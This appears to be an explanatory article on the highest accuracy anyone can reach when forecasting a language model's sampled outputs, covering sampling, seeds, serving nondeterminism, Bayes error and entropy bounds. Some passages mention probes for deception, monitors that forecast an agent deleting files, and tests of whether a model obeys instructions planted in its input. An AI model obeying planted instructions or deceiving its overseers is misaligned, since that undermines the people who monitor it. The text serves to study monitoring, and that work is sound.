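# Accuracy Ceilings for Forecasting Sampled Language Model Outputs

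## How a sampled output comes about, and what it means to forecast it

A large language model continues a prompt one piece of text at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, a sampling routine picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal in one run and a full answer in the next. A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster knows too little about the model. Even someone who knows everything about the model can be wrong, because the sampling is random. This randomness creates an accuracy ceiling, which is the highest share of correct forecasts that anyone can expect to reach with given information.

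Differences between sampled outputs became more important in practice once developers connected models to tools. A tool call is a piece of output in an agreed format that the surrounding software executes, for instance by searching the web or issuing a refund. Two chatbot answers with different wording often mean the same thing, but two runs of a customer-support agent differ in substance if one looks up the order and the other hands the case to a human.

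### One step of generation

Models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a single step of a toy model small enough to check by hand.

The toy prompt has three tokens: "refund", "order" and "please". The model passes them through layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, each token position has its own list of numbers, two in the toy and often thousands in a real model. The list at the last position matters most for what comes next. A mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into this list, so it can reflect the whole prompt. In the toy, the list at the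 last position is (1.0, 0.5).

The model then computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Every token has a learned list of numbers of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a learned constant. The token that starts an order lookup has the learned list (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three candidates in the toy vocabulary score 1.35 (escalate the case), 1.0 (ask for clarification) and −1.0 (deny the request). Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to one.

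The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total over all tokens. For the lookup token that gives 12.18 / 19.13, or 0.637. Most systems also allow a temperature T, a positive number by which the software divides every score first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out, as the toy scores show.

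| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens. The usual method is top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced. The software keeps the most likely tokens, as few as it takes for their probabilities to total at least p. It then sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to one. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, the toy example keeps only the lookup (0.637) and the escalation (0.202), which total 0.839. Rescaling raises their probabilities to about 0.759 and 0.241, and a clarifying question becomes impossible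 at this step.

The last step is to draw a token. The software in effect divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. It then generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. At T = 1 without truncation, the lookup segment runs from 0 to 0.637, so a draw of 0.50 selects lookup. A draw of 0.70 falls in the next segment, and the customer's case goes to a human.

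The computation before the draw is deterministic. With the same weights, tokens and numerical conditions, the layers, scores, softmax, temperature and truncation produce the same probabilities every time. Software normally makes the draw itself with a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose starting number, the seed, determines every number it produces. Someone who has the seed and can repeat the computation exactly can therefore reproduce a run token for token, and Hydari and Iqbal supply a script for doing this with two copies of the small model GPT-2. To a forecaster without the seed, the draw is effectively random.

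Commercial services do not always keep the numerical conditions constant. A server processes each user's prompt in a batch with others, and a change in batch size can change how the hardware groups its additions, which shifts the scores slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse their order, and all later tokens then follow from a different text. A deployed model is therefore not fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero, which software usually treats as an instruction to always take the top-scoring token (greedy decoding). Anthropic's *Migration guide* for its Claude models warns developers that this setting "never guaranteed identical outputs".

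Sampling helps avoid repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable continuation with GPT-2 produced repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced text that drifted into incoherence. They proposed top-p to avoid both problems. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues point out in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that newer models loop less, but sampling is still useful when someone wants several different completions. Often the user can't change the sampling settings. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature or top-p from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists both settings as unsupported unless the developer switches reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not permit. Temperature affects how predictable an output is, but a forecaster of these models has to work with the provider's settings.

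### From finished text to outcome

After each draw, the software appends the new token, and the next step starts from the longer text. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities each token had when it was drawn, so it shrinks quickly as the text grows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. Even if each token in a twenty-token sentence had a probability of 0.9, that exact sentence would appear in only about 12% of runs.

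Forecasters usually care about some feature of the text rather than its exact wording. To make that feature a definite target, they need a reading rule, which is a fixed procedure that takes the finished text and returns a label. This label is the outcome they forecast. An accuracy figure means little without its reading rule, because with the same model and prompt, a forecaster can do very well under "calls a tool" and fail almost always under "writes exactly this text". Other rules fall between these two. If the support agent looks up the order in one run and escalates in the next, the two runs have the same outcome under "calls a tool" but different outcomes under "calls the lookup tool".

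Researchers use different kinds of rules. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, treat each behaviour as a yes-or-no function of the answer. For multiple-choice questions, they find the chosen letter by pattern matching. To see whether a model obeyed an instruction planted in its input data, they search the answer for a string that would appear only if it had. For refusals, they ask a second language model to judge the text. If the judge labels the same text differently on different occasions, it is not a fixed rule, and its inconsistency will look like randomness in the model under study.

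Sometimes there is no obvious rule for deciding which outputs count as alike. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with thirteen researchers who work with language models and finds no shared idea among them of what a "distribution" of texts is. One of them had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and received many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether those stories count as alike depends on whether the reader cares about plots or names, and the texts don't determine which matters.

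Once a rule assigns each text to an outcome, each prompt has an outcome distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome for that prompt, model and sampling settings. An outcome's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts assigned to it. There are far too many texts to add up, so researchers run the model repeatedly and count how often each outcome occurs. The term "outcome distribution" comes from Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They used a second model to extract the final answer from each sampled text, then averaged over the samples, weighting each by its probability.

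Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits, so rarer outcomes carry more surprise. Entropy is the average surprise:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over the outcomes. Take a prompt that leads to a tool call in 70% of runs. A call carries 0.515 bits of surprise and the absence of one 1.737 bits, and the average is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits. An even split between two outcomes has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

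### Predictors and their forecasts

A predictor is any person, program or probe that forecasts an outcome before the model produces it. A probe is a small classifier trained to identify some property from a model's activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), for example, uses probes on activations from before the first token of the answer to predict whether the model will solve the task. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) instead forecasts the activations during the answer, then applies probes for behaviours such as deception and self-harm to those forecasts.

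A point forecast predicts a single outcome ("this run will call a tool"), while a probability forecast assigns a probability to every outcome ("70% call, 30% no call"). The accuracy ceiling applies to point forecasts, because each one is either right or wrong about its run, whereas probability forecasts need a different kind of score.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) separates predicting a property of the current run from predicting how the model would behave over many future runs. The second target is the outcome distribution or some statistic of it, so the correct answer doesn't depend on which output happens to be sampled. A predictor could know that distribution perfectly and still be wrong about the next run.

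An operator who learns that an agent is likely to issue a refund or delete a file can step in before it happens, while a monitor that checks only finished output may raise its alarm too late. Developers also use forecasts for debugging. Kortukov and colleagues trace how the likelihood of a behaviour changes from sentence to sentence to find the reasoning that led to an unwanted answer. Forecasts can also reduce computation, since a model can stop early if a probe indicates that it already has the correct answer. Philosophers have long argued over thought experiments with a very reliable predictor, such as Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor has filled a box with money only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. If the player is a sampled language model, the predictor's achievable reliability depends partly on the random draw.

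### A hundred prompts

In an invented example, a developer has 100 prompts and an assistant with access to one tool. The reading rule returns "call" if the finished text contains at least one valid tool call and "no call" otherwise. The model and its sampling settings stay the same, and every run makes fresh draws. The prompts fall into four groups.

| Number of prompts | Share of runs with a tool call |
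|---|---|
| 30 | 100% |
| 30 | 0% |
| 30 | 70% |
| 10 | 50% |

If the developer runs each prompt once, the expected number of tool calls is 30 + 0 + 21 + 5 = 56, an overall call rate of 56%. The shares in the table are stipulated to be exact, but nobody has exact shares for a real model.

In the invented set, 40% of the prompts are unsettled, which is realistic enough. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 from four open-weight reasoning models, using six sets of prompts that test for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. Between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and the set. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because ten runs will often miss an outcome that occurs one time in fifty.

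## Why no predictor can beat the probability of the likeliest outcome

Suppose the developer with the 100 prompts knows all four groups and their exact shares. Before running each prompt once, they forecast "call" or "no call". Sixty of the prompts are easy, since the model always calls the tool on half of them and never on the other half. On a prompt with a 70% call rate, the only two possible forecasts are "call", which is right in 70% of runs, and "no call", which is right in 30%. On a prompt with a 50% call rate, either forecast is right half the time.

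| Prompts | Call rate | Best forecast | Expected correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | call | 30 |
| 30 | 0% | no call | 30 |
| 30 | 70% | call | 21 |
| 10 | 50% | either | 5 |

The last column adds up to 86. In shares of the whole set:

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

The accuracy ceiling for this set is therefore 86%. It limits the expected share of correct forecasts, so a lucky developer may still get 90 right in a single pass.

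### The proof

Let Y be the outcome of a run, and let I be all the information a predictor has when it makes its forecast. This information may include the prompt, the model's weights, its activations and a log of earlier runs. The probability of outcome y given that information is p(y | I). A point forecast uses some rule g to pick one outcome based on I.

Hold the information fixed. The forecast is then a single outcome, g(I), and it is right exactly when the run produces that outcome:

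P(Y = g(I) | I) = p(g(I) | I) ≤ max_y p(y | I)

The inequality holds because no outcome can have a higher probability than the likeliest one. Averaging both sides over all the prompts and other information that the predictor might face, each weighted by how often it comes up, gives the ceiling:

expected accuracy ≤ E[ max_y p(y | I) ]

A predictor that always names the most likely outcome reaches the ceiling exactly, so the ceiling is the best achievable accuracy. It depends only on that outcome's probability, so dividing the remaining probability differently among the other outcomes changes the entropy but not the ceiling.

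Some predictors choose their forecasts partly at random. A second language model that someone asks for a forecast does so, for instance, if it samples its own answer. Let q(y | I) be the probability that such a predictor names y. If its random choices are independent of the draws in the run, it is right with probability

Σ q(y | I) p(y | I)

If a predictor randomizes, its chance of being right is a weighted average of the outcome probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Randomizing therefore can't improve expected accuracy, and it usually lowers it. For example, a predictor might imitate the model by forecasting "call" 70% of the time on prompts where "call" has a 70% probability. It would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, compared with 0.70 for always forecasting "call". Imitating the model this way on all 100 prompts would lower its expected accuracy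 from 86% to 82.4%.

In statistics, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with given information is called the Bayes error rate, and the rule of always picking the most likely class is called the Bayes classifier. The accuracy ceiling is one minus the Bayes error rate. In the example, the Bayes error rate is 14%, so the ceiling is 86%. In most classification problems, such as diagnosing a disease from a scan, nobody can rerun the same case to see how often the correct label would change. A developer can run a language model on the same prompt many times, which makes the Bayes error rate much easier to study.

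With two outcomes, forecasting the less likely one lowers expected accuracy by the difference between their probabilities. On a prompt with a 70% call rate, that difference is 0.4, so a developer who forecast "no call" on all 30 such prompts would expect 12 fewer correct forecasts and an overall accuracy of 74%. A predictor that put the call rate of those prompts at 95%, or at 51%, would lose no accuracy, because reaching the ceiling only requires ranking the likelier outcome first.

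Additional information never lowers the ceiling, because a predictor can ignore it. Someone who can't see the prompts, and knows only that 56% of runs lead to a call, does best by always forecasting "call" and has a ceiling of 56%. Seeing the prompts and knowing their call rates raises the ceiling to 86%. A predictor would need information about the random draw itself to go higher.

### Why activations do not raise the ceiling

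A model's activations may look like a source of such information, since they show what is going on inside the model just before it answers. But the model computes them from the prompt and the weights, and the sampling routine makes its first draw only afterwards. If x is the prompt, w the weights and a the activations at the end of the prompt, then a is a function of x and w. Adding it to the information changes no probability:

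p(y | x, w, a) = p(y | x, w)

If the developer runs one of the 70% prompts ten times, the activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time, apart from small rounding differences. A probe that reads those activations therefore makes the same forecast in all ten runs, whether or not the model goes on to call the tool. Activations from later in the answer differ between runs because they reflect tokens that the sampler has already drawn.

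Activations could contain less information than the prompt, because several operations inside a language model can map different inputs to the same value. This can't matter to a predictor that has all the activations, at every layer and every position, because the model itself computes the rest of the text from them. But many probes read only the last token's activations at a single layer, and these could in principle be identical for two prompts with different call rates.

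*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that the last token's activations alone almost surely identify the prompt. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a function of the model's weights. In standard architectures this function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper constructs one setting of the weights at which the activations differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of choosing weights that give both prompts the same activations, and the paper shows that training by gradient descent does not lead to such weights either.

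Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions, meaning two prompts with the same last-token activations. They compared about 5 billion pairs, drawn from 100,000 prompts in four datasets, and found none. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the final layer. They also give an algorithm that recovers the prompt from its activations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activations. The algorithm needs the activations of every position at a layer, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work.

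The proof has two exceptions. The model cannot distinguish two tokens with exactly the same learned representation, and quantization, which rounds numbers to a few bits to save memory, does not satisfy the smoothness assumption. If either exception made the activations lose part of the prompt, the ceiling for a probe that reads only those activations could fall below 86% but not rise above it.

Activations can still be very useful, because they make the outcome distribution easier to compute. The prompt and the weights determine the 70% call rate, but a person can't work it out by reading the prompt, and estimating it by sampling takes many complete runs. By the end of the prompt, the model has already done much of the relevant computation, and a probe may be able to read the result from a single pass. Text-only predictors lack the computing power to work out the distribution, so a probe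 can beat them, but the same 86% ceiling applies to both.

### Predictors that have the seed

The proof assumes that the sampler's draws are independent of the forecast, given the predictor's information. The obvious objection is that a computer program normally makes these draws, and its seed determines its random numbers.

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, a note on when a language model counts as simulating a coin toss, describes generation in a way that makes the point precise. He treats sampling as a function with two inputs, the next-token distribution and a random number r between 0 and 1. The same two inputs always give the same token. A whole run is then a deterministic function of the prompt and a list of random numbers, one for each token:

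text = F(x, r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

All the uncertainty comes from the random numbers. Simmons assumes that the person using the model can't see these numbers when choosing a prompt, and that they don't depend on the prompt. For a predictor that has the numbers and can carry out the computation, one outcome has probability 1, so its accuracy ceiling is 100% and the 14% error in the example disappears.

The objection is correct, so the error is irreducible only relative to what the predictor knows. The 86% applies to anyone who has the prompt, the weights and the activations but knows nothing about the draws. A coin toss is likewise unpredictable only relative to what people know. As Simmons points out, it is a physical process whose result follows from the starting conditions, and people call it random because they toss coins in ways that keep them from predicting the result.

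To use the seed, a predictor also needs to know how the software turns random numbers into tokens. The method in the previous section divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments. Many serving programs instead use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The toy scores were 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. If the random numbers are 0.2, 1.9, −0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 2.7, 3.25, 0.6 and −0.4, and the model escalates. When the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. A predictor without the seed therefore has the same ceiling under both methods, but the same seed can produce different texts. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual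 Generation From Language Models*, use this form to write a language model as a set of deterministic equations plus independent noise, in which the noise determines the whole text.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests replaying runs from a known seed, as a way for customers to check that a provider really runs the model it advertises. The provider and the checker share a seed, and the checker recomputes which token the sampler should have picked at each position. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. However, the checker had the provider's finished text and started every comparison from the correct preceding tokens, which a forecaster would have to generate. If each token matched independently with a probability of exactly 98%, a 100-token answer would match in full in only about 13% of runs. Forecasts of a coarse outcome such as "calls a tool" would do better, since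 many texts that differ in a few tokens still have the same outcome.

Independence can also fail when the forecaster isn't given the seed. Suppose a service uses the same seed for every request and, for simplicity, that a single draw r determines the outcome of each run. One prompt leads to a call when r is below 0.7, and another when r is below 0.5. On its own, the second prompt has a ceiling of 50%. If the first run had no call, r was at least 0.7, so the second run will have none either. If the first run had a call, the second has one with probability 5/7. For a forecaster who has seen the first result, the ceiling on the second prompt therefore rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 80%.

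Real runs use many draws, but the effect of reused noise does carry over from one prompt to another. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this effect for Gumbel-max sampling. If the sampler reuses the noise of an earlier run after the input changes, it picks the same token again whenever that token's odds relative to the alternatives have gone up. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this effect to generate student writing. It records the noise behind one piece of writing, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise, so that the new text stays similar to the old one. The 86% ceiling holds only if the developer's service makes fresh draws for every run, as the example stipulates.

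### When the forecast and the run have different distributions

The ceiling depends on the outcome distribution of the run being forecast, but a predictor often learns its probabilities from earlier runs, and conditions may have changed since then.

Changing the sampling settings can change the best forecast. Suppose the reading rule in the toy model returns "lookup" if the next token starts an order lookup and "other" otherwise. At a temperature of 1, "lookup" has a probability of 63.7% and is the best forecast. At a temperature of 2, its probability drops to 45.3%, and "other" becomes the best forecast with 54.7%. The lookup token is still the most likely single token, since temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, but the rule combines the other three tokens into one outcome, and their total probability is now higher. A predictor that learned its forecasts at a temperature of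 1 would still predict "lookup" at a temperature of 2 and be right in 45.3% of runs, compared with 54.7% for the best forecast.

Changes like this can happen without the user's knowledge. Different companies serve the same open-weight models, and Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in which some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on coarse statistics of tool calling. Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B and found that two wrapped the user's prompt in an older template with an older system prompt, so the model received different text from the same request. They also describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and systematically kept the sampler from picking the most likely tokens, so a forecaster who relied on the most likely token would have done badly during that time.

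The theorem still holds when the forecast comes from an old distribution and the run from a new one. The accuracy is then the new probability of the outcome that used to be likeliest, which can't exceed the new maximum probability. But a ceiling calculated before the change becomes unreliable. Suppose an update lowers the call rate on the developer's 70% prompts to 40%. The old forecasts are now right on 77% of the prompts, while the new ceiling is 83%. If the update instead raises the rate to 90%, the same forecasts are right on 92%. Sustained accuracy above the published 86% would then indicate a change in the model rather than a better predictor.

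### Rounding differences between runs

Changing the batch size can shift a model's scores slightly because it can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers store numbers with limited precision. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows how this affects whole texts. The lab's researchers asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, which removes random draws, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common complete text appeared 78 times.

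These counts give very different accuracy ceilings depending on what has to be forecast. A forecaster who doesn't know what else the server is processing could expect to predict the exact text in only about 7.8% of runs. If the task is only to predict which of the two birthplace phrases appears, the figure rises to about 99.2%. None of the uncertainty in either case comes from the sampler. Thinking Machines Lab traced it to changes in batch size as the load on the server varies. With replacement software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

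Most individual tokens are much less sensitive. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with other traffic on the server. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference.

Rounding also affects sampling at ordinary temperatures by shifting the token probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran multiple-choice questions 50 times each through four models, alongside other prompts that varied, and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Almost all of the variation was in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because under the softmax function a small change in a score barely moves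 a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. Rounding is therefore most likely to affect prompts whose outcome is uncertain.

It is less clear which serving conditions make the variation worse. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, testing batches of 2 to 16 on single processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports less variation with larger batches, testing batches of 8 to 32 on two or four processors, and suggests that spreading the work more widely reduces the build-up of errors. The set-ups differ too much to say which result is more general. The 2025 paper also reports that 32-bit numbers largely remove the variation, though they take twice the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists processor models, drivers and library updates among the other things that can alter the low-level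 arithmetic.

For the ceiling, it matters whether the predictor's probabilities cover the same mix of conditions as the run. If server load varies unpredictably in both, the rounding is one more source of randomness in the outcome distribution, and p(y | I) already averages over it. But the probabilities may be wrong if a developer measures call rates on an idle machine and forecasts runs on a busy one. Shifts of the size that Fu and colleagues found, a few percentage points, should rarely matter when one outcome has a 70% probability, because they won't change which outcome is likelier. Near 50% they can change the best forecast, but the wrong choice there lowers expected accuracy only slightly.

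Rounding also creates a small exception to the claim about activations. When the server's load affects the arithmetic, the activations depend on the load as well as the prompt and weights, so they can contain information that the prompt does not. Suppose a prompt has a call rate of 52% under one batch size and 48% under another, and the two are equally common. The ceiling is 50% for someone with only the prompt, but 52% for a probe that could detect the difference in the activations. At a temperature of zero the gain could be larger, because rounding alone may decide between two nearly tied tokens. Activations from the end of the prompt would still contain no information about the rounding in later steps.

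Engineers can remove these differences, but doing so slows generation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 seconds with an improved version of its deterministic software. Gond and colleagues found that one request for deterministic output among eleven could slow the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text the usual fast way, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes whatever follows a mismatch, so most of the slowdown falls on the requests that need determinism.

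A setting labelled "deterministic" does not always make outputs reproducible. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state always produce bit-identical scores and identical tokens, however the server schedules its work. A predictor that has the seed needs this property for its accuracy ceiling to be 100%. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. With Llama3.1-8B, most configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every kind of test, and vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons when the server split the prompt into pieces of different sizes. A mismatch in the last bits of a score rarely changes the token, so these failures are weak evidence of how often the text would differ. Qin and colleagues'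 own system matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons, across seven models.

### Forecasts that change the output

The proof also assumes that the forecast does not affect the run. This assumption can easily fail, because someone may act on the forecast or the model may read it.

A predictor that can steer the model can make its own forecasts come true. Suppose it forecasts "call" on a prompt where the model calls half the time, then adjusts the activations until a call is certain. It will be right every time, but it hasn't beaten the original model's 50% ceiling, because steering changes the outcome distribution and raises the ceiling to 100%. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same distinction formally by treating steering as replacing one of the equations that generate the text. In their experiments with GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, interventions aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions.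 A developer who steers a model on one kind of prompt therefore can't assume that call rates on other prompts stay the same.

The more often operators prevent the outcomes a monitor forecasts, the less accurate the monitor appears. If it forecasts that an agent will delete a file and the operator stops the run before that happens, the forecast looks wrong. To measure the monitor's accuracy, the developer needs runs in which nobody acts on the forecasts, for instance in a test environment where deleting a file does no harm.

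When the model reads the forecast, there is one outcome distribution for each forecast that the predictor might announce. Let p(y | x, f) be the probability of outcome y on prompt x after the announcement f. The announcement is right with probability p(f | x, f), so the best accuracy for a public forecast is

max_f p(f | x, f)

The best possible accuracy of a public forecast, one the model sees, can be far above or below the ordinary ceiling. Suppose a model calls a tool in half its runs on a prompt, and adding the line "you will call the tool" raises the rate to 90%. The public forecast "call" is then right in 90% of runs, although no hidden forecast about the original prompt could do better than 50%. If the prompt instead tells the model to do the opposite of any forecast it sees, and the model always obeys, every public forecast is wrong even though the model's behaviour isn't random.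 A second predictor who sees the public forecast and keeps their own hidden can be right every time.

The second predictor's success shows that the theorem still holds when the announcement is treated as part of the prompt. But call rates from runs without an announcement can't be used to judge forecasts that the model can read. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty by hiding the contents of the predictor's box from the player. A developer can do much the same by hiding each forecast from the model and anyone who could intervene until the run has finished.

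## What entropy does and does not say about the ceiling

The exact ceiling on accuracy is the probability of the most likely outcome, as the previous section proved. Entropy is related to this ceiling, since an outcome with zero entropy is certain and has a ceiling of 100%, but distributions with the same entropy can have very different ceilings. People often say that entropy itself sets the limit. *Quantum information theory*, for instance, introduces a standard result with the intuition that conditional entropy "limits how well we may perform this inference".

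| Outcome probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.000 | 50% |
| 0.773, 0.1135, 0.1135 | 1.000 | 77.3% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.971 | 60% |

A prompt with lower entropy can even have a lower ceiling. The 60/40 split has slightly less entropy than the three-way distribution, but its ceiling is 17 points lower. This happens because rare outcomes add more to entropy than their frequency suggests. In the three-way distribution, the two unlikely outcomes together occur in only 23% of runs but account for 71% of the entropy. The best point forecast is wrong on those runs regardless of how surprising each outcome is.

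### Fano's inequality and its converse

Entropy does confine the ceiling to a range. Let ε be the lowest achievable error rate, which is one minus the ceiling, and let M be the number of possible outcomes. Robert Fano derived a limit on the entropy in the early 1950s:

H(Y | I) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1)

The left side is the entropy of the outcome given the predictor's information. For the developer with 100 prompts, it is the entropy of each prompt's outcome distribution, averaged over the prompts. On the right, h(ε) is the entropy of a two-way split with probabilities ε and 1 − ε.

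Someone who knows the forecast could find out what happened by asking two questions, which correspond to the two terms on the right. The first is whether the forecast was right, and the answer carries at most h(ε) bits on average. The second is which of the other M − 1 outcomes occurred, and it is needed only in the fraction ε of runs where the forecast was wrong. Its answer carries at most log₂(M − 1) bits. Together the answers identify the outcome, so on average they must carry at least as many bits as its entropy, which means that the error rate must be high when the entropy is high.

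Sason and Verdú (2017) show in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* that equality holds exactly when the most likely outcome has the same probability on every prompt and the other outcomes share the rest equally. The distribution (0.773, 0.1135, 0.1135) meets this condition, so 77.3% is the highest ceiling possible with three outcomes and one bit of entropy. With 1,001 possible outcomes, one bit allows a ceiling of about 93.5%, because a few runs with very unlikely outcomes can contribute almost all the entropy.

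A converse bound limits the error from above. With entropy in bits,

ε ≤ ½ H(Y | I)

Entropy in bits is at least twice the lowest achievable error, a result Sason and Verdú credit to several earlier papers, including one by Hellman and Raviv. Let p be the highest outcome probability on one prompt, so the lowest achievable error is 1 − p. If p is at least ½, merge all the other outcomes into one. Merging can't increase entropy, so the original entropy is at least h(p), the entropy of the two remaining outcomes. Because h(p) is concave, it lies on or above the straight line 2(1 − p), which it meets at p = ½ and p = 1. If p is below ½, every outcome has at least log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, which is more than 2(1 − p). The bound holds on every prompt, so it also holds for the averages over prompts.

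The converse is useless at two or more bits of entropy, where it only limits the error to at most 100%. Another bound that Sason and Verdú list, ε ≤ 1 − 2^(−H) with H in bits, is tighter above one bit. For four equally likely outcomes, which have two bits of entropy, it gives the exact error, 75%.

In the example, the 30 prompts with a 70% call rate have 0.881 bits each, the ten even prompts have one bit each, and the other 60 have none. The mean entropy is

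0.3 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.364 bits

With two outcomes, log₂(M − 1) is zero, so Fano's inequality becomes 0.364 ≤ h(ε) and the error is at least 7.0%. By the converse bound, the error is at most 18.2%. The ceiling therefore lies between 81.8% and 93.0%, and its true value is 86%.

The mean entropy alone cannot narrow that range, because both ends are possible. If 36.4% of the prompts were even splits and the rest were certain, the mean entropy would be 0.364 bits and the ceiling 81.8%. If every prompt had a 93.0% chance of one outcome, the mean entropy would be the same but the ceiling would be 93.0%. The uncertainty comes from averaging over prompts. For a single prompt with two outcomes, an entropy of 0.881 bits corresponds only to a 70/30 split, so a developer who kept the entropy of each such prompt could calculate the ceiling exactly.

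### Min-entropy

One kind of entropy does give the limit exactly. The min-entropy of a distribution is the surprise of its likeliest outcome:

H∞ = −log₂ max p(y)

The ceiling is 2^(−H∞), where H∞ is the min-entropy. An even split has a min-entropy of 1 bit and the three-way distribution has 0.371 bits, although their ordinary entropies are equal. Both measures belong to a family defined by Alfréd Rényi, with a parameter α that controls how heavily the larger probabilities count. Ordinary entropy is the case α = 1, and min-entropy is the limit as α goes to infinity, where only the largest probability matters. Entropies in this family never rise as α grows, so min-entropy is never higher than ordinary entropy.

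For a set of prompts, the order of the steps matters. Sason and Verdú use a definition that first averages the largest probabilities and then takes the logarithm:

H∞(Y | I) = −log₂ E[ max_y p(y | I) ]

In the example this is −log₂ 0.86 = 0.218 bits, which converts back to the ceiling of 86%. Averaging the min-entropies of the individual prompts instead gives 0.254 bits, which converts to 83.8%, lower than the actual ceiling.

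Min-entropy is the ceiling expressed on a logarithmic scale, so it adds no new information. Ordinary entropy is still the right measure for other purposes, such as finding the lowest expected loss of a probability forecast under logarithmic scoring.

### Exact texts and their meanings

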